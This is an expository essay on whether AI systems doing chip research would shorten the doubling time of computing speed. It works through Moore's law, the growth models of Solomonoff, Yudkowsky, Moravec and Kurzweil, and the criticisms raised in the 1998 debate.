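# Would AI researchers shorten the doubling time of computing speed? What drives progress in chips

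## Doubling times and two ways to read a trend

Computer chips have improved at a fairly steady exponential pace since the early 1960s. The number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the calculating) on a chip has doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. The amount of computation a chip performs and the amount a dollar buys have grown at similar rates. The human researchers and engineers who made this progress think no faster today than they did in 1965.

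If chips double in speed every two years under human researchers, their doubling time is two years. AI systems may take over much of the work of improving chips, and the doubling time might then shrink with each round, because a faster chip would make the AI researchers faster and they might finish the next chip sooner. It might also stay the same or lengthen, since the next improvement may be harder to find, and since factories and experiments take time however quickly anyone thinks.

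### What Moore observed

Gordon Moore's original observation was about cost. Moore, who then ran the research laboratories of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, pointed out in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that putting more components on one piece of silicon makes each of them cheaper, up to a point. Past that point the circuit is so complex that too many copies are defective, and the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. That number had been roughly doubling every year, and Moore expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. He did not forecast speed, but he noted that smaller structures can run faster for the same power per unit of area.

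Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, broke the growth down by cause in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). The most complex chips held about 65,000 times as many components as in 1959. He estimated that larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", chiefly designs that wasted less of the surface. He thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. The two-year figure remained in common use, although many writers on AI use eighteen months.

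Up to 1975 the count had still doubled about every year, but Moore now expected the doubling time to lengthen, for specific reasons. No physical law sets the doubling time. Moore wrote in 1965 that "only the engineering effort is needed" to raise the share of chips that come out of the factory working. Physics does limit how far the process can go. In 1975 Moore named two limits, the charge on the electron and the atomic structure of matter, and judged both to be far off when the lines on a chip were five micrometres wide. Factories now work close to the scale of individual atoms, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a 2026 overview from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

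Expectations also helped set the pace. Companies came to believe that their competitors would deliver the next doubling on time, so they invested to avoid falling behind. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law* describes the result as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore came to a similar view, describing his law as something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

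This complicates any reading of the trend, because a straight line on a graph may reflect a schedule that firms kept by spending whatever it took. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the possibility that Intel adjusted its research spending to meet the expected pace while the underlying difficulty of the work rose and fell irregularly. He thought someone at Intel must have made such decisions, but saw no obvious way to check this from public data.

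### Several measures of a better chip

People now use "Moore's law" loosely for a family of trends, with doubling times that Yudkowsky puts at twelve months to three years. It is easy to switch from one trend to another when arguing about AI researchers, so it helps to distinguish them.

Transistor count is the measure closest to the one Moore used. Clock speed is the number of sequential steps a processor takes per second, and for decades its rise made the same program run faster on each new machine. That trend broke down in 2004, though transistors kept getting denser. Since then, chips have improved mainly by doing more calculations in parallel.

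Computation per chip counts all those parallel calculations together. For AI chips, Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, doubling every year and a half. Some of that growth comes from using less precise numbers, which AI developers found work well in their programs. Chips now handle numbers of 8 or even 4 bits where they once used 32, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles the throughput. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, held the format fixed at 16 bits and found growth of 36% a year, which gives the doubling time in the title. The number format explains at least part of the gap between the two figures, but it can add little more growth because 4-bit numbers can hardly get any shorter.

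Computation per dollar has grown more slowly than computation per chip, because newer chips cost more. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance has therefore doubled more than seven times per chip but only about five times per dollar. Over the longer period since the early 2010s, computation per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years.

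Since 2023, the doubling time for performance per dollar has been 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.4 to 2.3. Epoch AI calculated performance per dollar by dividing the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the amount buyers spent on them. It rose only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then climbed steeply as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The data cover only twelve quarters and include one large change of generation, so they are weak evidence that the pace has quickened.

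The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. That total grows because factories make more chips as well as better ones, so it is a poor measure of how fast chip technology improves.

The choice of measure matters for researchers who run on chips. To make an AI researcher think twice as fast, a new chip has to carry out the steps of a single mind in half the time. A chip that only halves the price of computation lets the same budget pay for twice as many researchers, each thinking at the old speed. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, held that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. In his scenario, the researchers are human minds copied into software, and he had to assume that added parallelism would still speed up each mind. His reason was that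 brains are highly parallel and the copies would not yet be running on as many processors as they could use.

### Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time stays constant, and superexponentially when each doubling takes less time than the one before. Hyperbolic growth is an extreme kind of superexponential growth in which doubling times shrink so fast that the equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

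The equation X′ = gX^φ, which Sandberg discusses for the growth of knowledge in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, covers most of the cases. Here X is the quantity, X′ is its rate of growth, g is a constant, and the exponent φ expresses how strongly the level already reached affects further growth. Each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the previous one. With φ = 0, the quantity grows by the same amount every year, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. With φ = 1, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential. With φ = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last.

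Every case in the table starts with a doubling time of 24 months. In the second row, successive doublings take 24 months divided by one, two, three, four and so on; these figures do not come from the equation.

| Kind of growth | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Time for an endless series of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (φ = 1) | 24 months | 24 | 24 | 24 | unlimited |
| Superexponential, never infinite | 24 months | 12 | 8 | 6 | unlimited |
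| Hyperbolic (φ = 2) | 24 months | 12 | 6 | 3 | 48 months |
| Slower than exponential (φ = 0) | 24 months | 48 | 96 | 192 | unlimited |

The two middle rows are similar at first. Four doublings, a sixteenfold gain, take 50 months in the first and 45 in the second, compared with 96 under exponential growth. But the sum 24 + 12 + 8 + 6 + … grows without limit, while 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … never exceeds 48. The hyperbolic equation therefore gives a finite answer at any time before 48 months, but none at 48 months.

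An infinity of this kind means that the equation must fail before the date arrives, though it may still hold earlier. Sandberg compares this to theories of gravity, whose equations also contain infinities but which physicists use with confidence everywhere else. He argues that a growth model should be judged by how well it fits the past and present, and that an infinity in its future is a sign that some factor outside the model will take over. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of the idea of runaway machine intelligence, likewise grants that the laws of physics rule out the infinite version. He adds that human thinking is probably nowhere near the physical limits, so speeds could go far beyond it before reaching them.

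### Calendar time and researcher time

The historical record of chip progress shows improvement over calendar time. It could equally well show improvement over researcher time, the thinking time that researchers experience. Human researchers experience one year of researcher time per calendar year. If t is calendar time and y is researcher time, both in years, then "chips double every two calendar years" means that speed grows as 2^(t/2), and "chips double every two years of research work" means that it grows as 2^(y/2). As long as y equals t, the two formulas give the same number at every date.

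In the best-known version of this point, Yudkowsky says the data fit two hypotheses equally well. One is that computing speed grows exponentially with the number of times Mars has orbited the Sun, and the other is that it grows exponentially with the time researchers have spent on it. Only a change in how fast researchers think could separate the two, and no such change has happened, so a longer data series would not help.

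Suppose computing speed has been doubling every two years, and researchers begin to think ten times as fast. If progress depends on calendar time, the next doubling still takes two years, during which the researchers experience twenty years of work. If progress depends on the time researchers experience, the next doubling takes two years of their time, which is about ten weeks of calendar time.

Chip engineers already use computers that keep getting faster, but this doesn't test what would happen if the researchers themselves ran on the chips. Yudkowsky drew this distinction by asking how the pace would change if Intel's engineers in 2008 had to use computers from 1998, or received sealed machines from 2018. He guessed that a doubling would take nineteen months with the older computers and seventeen with the newer ones, compared with the normal eighteen. Researchers running as software would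 speed up far more. On his assumptions, chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast. He admitted that his guess about Intel was an outsider's, and one reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would buy clusters of the older machines and lose little time. Even if the reader was right, the two-year figure already includes the help from better tools, since they are part of the historical record, but it doesn't include the effect of faster thought.

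In the 1970s the economist Robert Lucas warned that a relationship measured under one policy may break down when the policy changes. His example was the trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which shifted once the US central bank tried to exploit it. Yudkowsky applies the warning to chips. A trend measured while researchers worked at a constant speed may not hold if their speed changes, so a forecaster has to ask what causes the trend. He also notes that a sceptic would reply that people can count the transistors on a chip, but nobody has measured "knowledge" or "difficulty".

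The researcher-time reading has two complications. First, Yudkowsky's 2008 framing counts experimenting and building as researcher time, along with thinking, and he supposed that robotic hands and sensors would speed up along with the minds. If only thinking speeds up, part of the work will still take as long as before, and the doubling time should fall by less than the gain in thinking speed. Second, Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into successive generations of processors, so "two years of research work" has always meant two years of work by a growing workforce. A fixed team of AI researchers, however fast, might not sustain the same doubling time, even measured in the time the team experiences.

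### Three answers

One answer is that the doubling time would shrink. If speed doubles with every two years of researcher time, each doubling takes half as much calendar time as the last. Chalmers calls this argument the "speed explosion" and traces it to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, who has since dropped the case from hardware trends. A second answer is that the doubling time would stay the same. Yudkowsky reports a 2001 exchange in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence was exactly what would keep Moore's law on its historical schedule. A third answer is that rising difficulty would cancel the speed-up, or more than cancel it. The blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of chess programs, whose playing strength grew only linearly despite exponential gains in computing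 power and algorithms.

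## The case that doubling times would shrink

The earliest mathematical version of the argument concerns the number of researchers more than their speed. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) supposed that machines with the problem-solving ability of a human scientist already existed, and that someone spent a fixed sum every year on more of them to do computer science research. Their research would make computing cheaper, so the same sum would buy more machines the next year, and those would do more research.

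Solomonoff estimated that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He expected it to halve every two years once machines had doubled the size of the research community.

### A growing population of researchers

His model has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The size of the research community, humans and machines together, is c, and the human community alone counts as 1. The computing power a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is the yearly budget, and R = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. In the first equation, the community grows by whatever the budget buys. In the second, the growth rate of x is proportional to the size of the community. The constant A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173 per year, so that a community of size 1 reproduces the old four-year doubling time. The doubling time of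 x is two years at c = 2 and under five months at c = 10.

The two equations combine into one. The second is the same as dx/dt = Acx. Multiplying both sides by R and replacing Rx with dc/dt gives R dx/dt = Ac dc/dt. The left side is the rate at which dc/dt changes, and the right side is the rate at which Ac²/2 changes, so dc/dt and Ac²/2 can differ only by a constant. The starting values fix that constant:

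dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the c² term outweighs the rest and growth becomes hyperbolic, so each doubling of the community takes half as long as the last. For any budget above zero, c reaches infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff gave that date for three budgets, and integrating the equation directly gives slightly earlier dates.

| Yearly budget R | Solomonoff's time to infinity | Direct integration |
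|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

His figures are about a tenth of a year too long, which doesn't affect the argument. A budget a hundred times smaller postpones the date by only 17 years, because ordinary progress keeps making the machines cheaper.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of halving would bring that down to about $100 million. At that price, spending $10 million a year would give R = 0.1, and the model would reach infinity in about eleven years. He called infinity "a bit high" but thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

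On those figures the community doubles after 5.3 years and reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 and a hundred times after 10.9, about six weeks before the infinity. By then the cost of computing has to have halved thirteen times, making it some 8,700 times cheaper than at the start. The old trend would have produced fewer than three halvings in those eleven years. Solomonoff too took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and he identified the continued fall in computing costs as the critical assumption. Costs had kept falling only because engineers moved to radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For technologies that nobody had yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

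In this model, a better chip makes new artificial researchers cheaper but doesn't speed up the existing ones. Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the "speed explosion" and, in a footnote, with a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. The equations fit the population explosion better, so they depend on the assumption that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. Solomonoff questioned this assumption in an afterword, though in the opposite direction from most critics. He expected a machine with n times the capacity to be much more than n times as productive, because its parts would have full access to one another, while human scientists have to communicate through speech. He also suspected that he had underestimated the cost of a brain's worth of hardware by a factor of three to ten, and thought the two errors would tend to cancel.

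### Faster researchers

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the argument, from his 1996 web essay *Staring into the Singularity*, computing speed doubles with every two years of researcher time. Once AI systems match human researchers, each doubling also makes the AI researchers work twice as fast. Computing speed then grows hyperbolically, with successive doublings taking 24, 12, 6, 3, … months, which add up to 48 months.

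The same assumption written as an equation gives a shorter time. Let y be the researcher time that has passed, in months, so that speed is 2^(y/24). Researchers who run on the chips gain researcher time at exactly that speed:

dy/dt = 2^(y/24)

The calendar time needed for y months of research is then (24/ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−y/24)). This never exceeds 24/ln 2, or 34.6 months, however large y becomes. Each doubling still takes half as long as the one before, but the first takes only 17.3 months, the second 8.7 and the third 4.3. In the series, researchers use their old chips until the new ones are finished, then all switch at once. In the equation, every small improvement reaches them immediately, so they already speed up during the first doubling.

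Actual chips come in generations, which is closer to the series, but the series also assumes that each generation reaches the researchers in half the time of the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, isolates this "generation time", the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, and shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. A fixed upgrade schedule would therefore rule out infinite growth at a finite date, but most of the acceleration would remain. If new chips could reach the researchers only once every 24 months, the researchers would run twice as fast after the first 24 months. In the next 24 they would get through 48 months of research, enough for two more doublings, which would bring them to 8 times their original speed. Another 24 months at that speed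 would be enough for eight more doublings, bringing them to 2,048 times the original speed. Six years of the old trend would have given a factor of 8.

Chalmers separates the speed explosion from the intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. He says that either could in principle happen without the other, but that they would work particularly well together. If every two years of researcher time produced a machine twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and this could go on indefinitely, infinitely many generations would fit into four calendar years, and both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level.

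This argument doesn't depend on Moore's law lasting forever. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky described a method that works with any forecast of the speed chips would reach after each year of work by human researchers. The method treats those years as years of researcher time. If speed would have grown exponentially under human researchers, it grows hyperbolically under researchers who run on the chips. If it would have grown by a constant amount each year, it grows exponentially. If it would have grown only as the square root of time, it grows by a constant amount each year.

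Faster researchers would also shorten a period of stagnation. Yudkowsky imagined a case in which chips stopped improving in 2020 and the next doubling took human engineers ten years of work. Researchers running 64 times as fast as humans would do that work in about eight weeks.

In 2013, Yudkowsky offered an extreme case against extrapolating the calendar trend. He argued that physics permits thought at least a million times faster than ours, based on the brain's energy use and the speed of its signals, which is less than a millionth of the speed of light. Minds that fast would experience a year in 31 seconds, and he asked whether anyone would still expect them to take eighteen months to produce their next generation of computers. The example is persuasive against a strict calendar rule, but it doesn't help estimate how much faster chips would improve, because the million-fold speedup applies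 only to thinking that doesn't have to wait for the outside world.

### Humans and machines working together

Both of Yudkowsky's formulas begin when machines take over all the research. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec also modeled the period before that. He called the world's stock of knowledge W and the speed of computers V. He assumed that each fixed addition to knowledge multiplies speed by a fixed factor, so that V = exp(W) in units that make all the constants equal to one.

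If a constant number of humans add to knowledge (W) at a steady pace, then dW/dt = 1 and computing speed (V) grows as exp(t), which is Moore's law. If computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V. This is Yudkowsky's equation with different symbols, and its solution, V = −1/t, reaches infinity at t = 0.

Moravec thought the mixed case was the most realistic. In it, humans keep working at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more, so dW/dt = 1 + V. Because V = exp(W), the growth rate of V equals dW/dt, or 1 + V. When machines contribute as much as humans, V is 1, so the growth rate is 2 and the doubling time is half its old value. Solomonoff had given the same figure for the point at which the machine community matches the human one.

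The solution is V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1). Converted to an original doubling time of 24 months, it gives the following course.

| Machines' contribution compared with humans' | Doubling time at that moment | Time left until the equation reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.8 months | 13.3 years |
| 10% | 21.8 months | 6.9 years |
| 100% | 12 months | 2 years |
| 1,000% | 2.2 months | 3.3 months |

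The early shortening would be hard to detect. When machines contribute a tenth as much as humans, the doubling time has shortened by about two months, and the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of the recent trend is several times as large. But on Moravec's assumptions, less than seven years remain at that point. A steady trend today is weak evidence against the mixed case because the equation also produces a nearly steady trend until machines do a substantial share of the work.

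Moravec considered V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". He had in mind independent inventions whose benefits multiply. For example, a better sorting algorithm halves the computation a task needs, a simpler processor design doubles the computation from the same number of circuits, and a new type of circuit doubles the number that fit in a given space. But much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching a growing store of knowledge may take more and more computation.

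He therefore tried weaker assumptions and was surprised by how weak they could be. The solution still reaches infinity in a finite time with V = exp(√W), and also with V = W², which he interpreted as both the speed and the number of computers growing in proportion to knowledge. With V = W, growth is only exponential. In 1999 he could not solve the cases between W and W², but Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that any exponent above one leads to infinity in a finite time. An exponent close to one only delays the date. If growth follows X′ = gX^1.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last. If the first takes 24 months, all the doublings together take about 30 years.

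A narrow range of equations produces growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. One example is dx/dt = x(1 + log x). If the logarithm is squared, x does reach infinity. Sandberg reports that in growth models generally, even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

Moravec's exponent, r, measures the returns to research. If computing speed is V = W^r, where W is the total research done so far, then speed doubles r times whenever W doubles. For a fixed population of AI researchers, whose output rises only because their chips get faster, doubling times shrink if r is above one and lengthen if it is below one.

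Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that steadily rising difficulty could not prevent the acceleration. He reasoned that human engineers had improved chips exponentially, and that a difficulty curve steep enough to prevent the acceleration would have made their progress slower than that. This is correct for a workforce of constant size. But Intel's research effort grew exponentially, and with such growth V = W^r gives exponential progress for any positive r, even one below 1. Elsewhere in the same report, Yudkowsky supplied part of what the argument needs by observing that computing power had doubled faster than Intel's investment in research and factories, which would put r above 1.

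### The criticisms of 1998

In an early objection to Yudkowsky's essay, Leitl (1996) denied that computer power doubled every two years. Writing on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology, Leitl said that chips were already close to saturation and that the speed at which they could fetch data from memory was hardly rising. Leitl expected one more jump when highly parallel machines became common, then a halt at the limits of optical chip-making. Progress did not halt, though chipmakers did turn to parallel designs after 2004.

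A fuller debate followed in September 1998. The economist Robin Hanson had invited 34 people to comment on the technological singularity described by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Thirteen responded, and the discussion then moved to the Extropians list for two weeks (Hanson, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). During those weeks, Hanson (1998) criticised Yudkowsky's scenario in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, after calling it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth.

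Hanson was unsure whose computing power was supposed to set the pace. If it was the brainpower of all humanity plus its computers, the theory was hard to reconcile with history, since the human population grew greatly over long periods in which computing hardware did not improve. If it was only the brainpower at work on hardware research, the pace should have risen in proportion to the number of researchers, and he did not think it had, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He didn't expect that doubling the number of hardware researchers the following year would double the rate of progress, and he doubted that putting crowds of people to work on computers in 1700 would have achieved much.

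These examples all change the number of researchers, so they count directly against Solomonoff's equations, which depend on that number. They count less against the idea that faster researchers would speed up progress. Computer researchers in 1700 would have lacked discoveries that had to come first, and adding more people would not have let them make those discoveries all at once. A faster team could have worked through them in order more quickly, to the extent that thinking was the bottleneck. Yudkowsky later made this point about Intel, which spent around 17% of its sales on research and could have afforded to double its research staff. Because it did not, he inferred that Intel expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on earlier ones. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, pointed out that Intel might instead have been waiting to build on discoveries made elsewhere.

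Damien Sullivan (1998) replied on the list, disputing the premise that "constant, unenhanced minds" had produced the historical trend. He argued that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, with software that laid out and simulated the circuits before they were built. Without the previous generation, nobody could have designed the current one in two years, and perhaps not at all. This feedback loop had produced exponential growth, and Sullivan saw no reason why the next step should be explosive.

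Yudkowsky (1998) conceded more than his critics had asked for. He answered that the scenario was an introduction to the idea of positive feedback and did not describe a plausible future. He also said that nothing justified continuing the doubling forever or assuming that AI systems would have exactly human abilities. He still thought the scenario useful as a "least-case argument", because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought, all of which would make progress faster.

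Hanson (1998) rejected this defence. He replied that the scenario might be far too optimistic in other respects, so Yudkowsky had to answer the criticisms before using it as a lower limit. Hanson was right on this point, because leaving out some factors that speed growth up does not make an estimate cautious if it also leaves out factors that slow growth down. Hanson also asked for a technical analysis of the timing, but Yudkowsky (1998) declined. He wrote that economic equations had never predicted the course of the human race, and that it would be dishonest to use mathematics to make his rough models look more rigorous than they were. Moravec's short note appeared five months later.

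### Using computers and running on them

Sullivan's objection was still circulating ten years later, when Yudkowsky answered it with the Intel thought experiment, which tests the strength of a feedback loop by changing one input and seeing how much the output changes. He guessed that the loop is weak when engineers only use computers, since older or newer machines would change Intel's doubling time by just a month or so. The loop would be much stronger if the engineers ran on the chips, because faster chips would then speed up their work by the same factor.

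He compared the weak loop to a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single $10,000 bond. The bond pays $500 a year, so he has in some sense put money back into his earning power, but his savings still grow linearly. They would grow exponentially only if he kept reinvesting the interest.

Yudkowsky invited anyone from Intel to correct his guess, and a commenter named Jed did. Jed had worked there, including two years in process engineering (developing manufacturing methods), and reported that progress rose almost in proportion to computing power. A chip's speed depends on its slowest signal paths, which engineers find and fix by simulating the physics. Better simulations let them leave less margin for error. One colleague had used a computer-controlled electron microscope to watch charge move through a working chip, and found the source of manufacturing faults that nobody else could diagnose.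 Jed also rejected the suggestion that Intel could replace fast machines with clusters of slower ones, because few people could write software that ran well across many processors. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't known how much the work relied on physical simulation.

When Yudkowsky asked for numbers, Jed guessed that computers from ten years in the future would make the design cycle hundreds of times faster. But the number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process. Developing a new process takes a lot of physical experimentation, much of which better computers would not speed up, so Jed conservatively assumed no speedup at all. On those assumptions, Intel would produce far more adventurous designs, but the transistor count would grow on its old schedule. Another commenter also believed that the bottleneck was getting smaller circuits to work reliably.

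Jed's testimony matters for AI researchers because they would lose an advantage that human engineers have had, which is that their computers get faster every few years relative to their own thinking. AI researchers would run on the chips and speed up along with their tools, so they would never experience their computers as getting faster.

If minds, hands and computers all speed up by the same factor, research must speed up by that factor too, because the whole laboratory is running faster. So the more of the historical pace we attribute to faster computers, the less we can attribute to speed of thought. If faster computers contributed nothing, moving the researchers onto the chips makes each doubling take half as long as the last. If the pace of research rose with the square root of computer speed, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If it rose in full proportion, the doubling time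 stays the same. Applying Jed's "close to linear" to all of chip development would therefore remove the acceleration. But Jed was confident of it only for design, and the true figure for the whole process is probably between the extremes.

Tim Tyler, whose view the essay set out to rebut, argued that the experiment tested too little. Intel's chips also help the people who write its software, build its other equipment and publish what its engineers read, so he thought changing only Intel's own computers would miss most of the feedback. Hanson commented that growth need not accelerate just because factors form a loop in which each helps the next to grow. He also called Yudkowsky's model extremely stark compared with even the simplest standard growth models.

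Yudkowsky called this scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". To keep the model simple, he assumed that everyone in the economy was running on the chips, including the customers and the investors who pay for factories.

### Better algorithms before faster chips

In 2013 Yudkowsky still expected researchers running on computers to produce "a new Moore's Law bounded far below by the previous one", meaning a trend much faster than the old one. But he no longer thought that Moore's law would play much of a role in an intelligence explosion, or that faster hardware would be a main cause of continuing growth.

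One reason was the delay in building the new factories that a new generation of chips needs. An AI system looking for the best return on its effort would choose improvements that it could reinvest sooner. He compared an investment that pays 100-fold after a year with one that grows by 0.1% every hour, which compounds to more than 6,000-fold over a year. An AI system could get gains on the shorter timescale by rewriting its own software or renting existing computers. He expected it to wait for new chips from conventional factories only when it had run out of other options.

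Yudkowsky also expected better algorithms to yield more than better hardware. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, performed 11.8 billion operations per second and had a rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached a rating of 3,202 on an ordinary processor performing 2.4 billion operations per second. It played much better with about a fifth of the computing power, although chess programmers had put far less effort into their work than Intel puts into improving chips. Chess is a narrow example, and Yudkowsky admitted that the returns to better thinking in general are harder to connect to anything observable. He informally ranked more minds lowest, larger or faster minds above them, and better-designed minds highest.

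Chip progress would matter more if the first capable AI system already used a large share of the world's computing power, because the system might then be hard to speed up without new hardware. Yudkowsky could not rule this out, but he noted that a system needing so much hardware would probably have poor algorithms, and so would have more to gain from improving them.

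## The case that the trend would hold

Yudkowsky and Moravec derived a curve from a theory of how research improves chips. Ray Kurzweil and Robin Hanson start from long historical records and distrust theories that depart from them. Neither expects chips to keep doubling at exactly today's interval. Kurzweil expects doubling times to shrink gradually, with no break when machines take over the research. Hanson expects one large jump and then a new steady pace.

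### Kurzweil's long curve

Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, so Kurzweil (2001) looked further back in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Steady exponential growth would have made a straight line on his graph, but the line bent upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

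In his account, each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off, and engineers move to another as the old one nears its limits. He expected flat integrated circuits to reach their limits by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace them. He treats the long-run trend as the primary fact, and particular technologies and researchers as the means by which it continues. He grants that unaided humans will eventually think too slowly to keep up, and he expects machine intelligence to continue the trend after that.

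The best support for this view is that the trend has already held while chip design changed almost completely. On Edge, a website for essays and talks by scientists, Kurzweil recalled that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper. Fifty years later, they chose some high-level parameters and computers worked out the twelve levels of design below. Since the trend held as machines took over so much of the work, it might hold if they take over the rest, although none of those machines made the engineers themselves think faster.

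Kurzweil fitted the 49 machines with a formula, in which S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The doubling time follows from the slope. It is 4.1 years in 1900 and halves every 57 years.

| Year | Doubling time on the curve | What $1,000 buys on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 49 months | one calculation every 28 hours |
| 1950 | 27 months | about one calculation per second |
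| 2000 | 14 months | 2.5 billion per second |
| 2023 | 11 months | one human brain (10¹⁶ per second) |
| 2049 | 8 months | all human brains together (10²⁶ per second) |

Between 2023 and 2049, $1,000 of hardware goes from matching one person to matching all of humanity. If machines take over chip research at all, they should do it in those years. Yet the doubling time shrinks only from 11 months to 8, at the same gradual rate as in the century before.

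Computation per dollar has not followed Kurzweil's formula since 2001. The formula predicts between thirteen and fourteen doublings from 2012 to 2025, but the 2.5-year doubling time that Epoch AI estimates for roughly that period gives about five. The doubling time has lengthened, although the formula predicted that it would keep shrinking. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* similarly complains that the charts in his 2005 book include technologies he picked because they fit his law and leave out many that violate it.

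### An equation that never reaches infinity

Kurzweil also has a model of why the curve looks as it does. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to that book, computing power V is proportional to knowledge W, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is exponential growth. In this model, computers do the research and keep getting faster, but the doubling time stays the same. Each doubling of V takes twice as much new knowledge as the last, and machines that are twice as fast produce it in the same time. These effects cancel exactly only because the model makes V proportional to W, which is equivalent to assuming that r = 1.

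Kurzweil gets the upward bend by adding spending on computation, N, which itself grows exponentially, so that dW/dt = c₂NV. The growth rate of knowledge then rises in proportion to spending, so the extra acceleration comes entirely from the growing budget. He calls the result double exponential growth, meaning exponential growth whose rate also grows exponentially.

This is hard to reconcile with his own data. In his fit, the growth rate of computing power rises 3.4-fold over the century. Spending on computation, which he put at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, must have risen far more than that since 1900. If growth had followed spending as the model requires, the curve would have bent upward much more sharply. An obvious possible explanation is that improvements became harder to find.

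Kurzweil calls the assumption that V is proportional to W conservative, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. Taken literally, that remark leads to Moravec's equation V = exp(W), in which V becomes infinite in a finite time. Kurzweil objected to that equation in correspondence with Moravec and Vinge between 1999 and 2003. He pointed out that exponential gains in computation often produce only linear gains in knowledge, as in chess and speech recognition. A fixed chess program needs exponentially more computing power to search a few moves deeper, and Yudkowsky notes that its rating seems to rise in step with the depth.

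If research is like chess, knowledge (W) grows at a rate set only by the logarithm of computing power (V), or dW/dt = log V in Moravec's notation. Moravec assumes that V = exp(W), so log V equals W and dW/dt = W. Knowledge then grows exponentially, and computing power grows as a double exponential. Even under Moravec's optimistic assumption about how much knowledge improves chips, computing power does not become infinite in a finite time if faster chips add to knowledge this weakly.

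The equation Kurzweil preferred is

dk/dt = k(1 + log k)

where k is knowledge. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* justifies the logarithm as a network effect. When a network grows, its value to each user rises with the logarithm of its size, so the value of the whole is proportional to n log n for n users. Kurzweil also found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. Starting from k = 1, the solution is k = exp(eᵗ − 1). (The appendix gives exp(eᵗ), which solves the equation without its first term.) The growth rate of k is eᵗ, which rises forever but is finite at every date.

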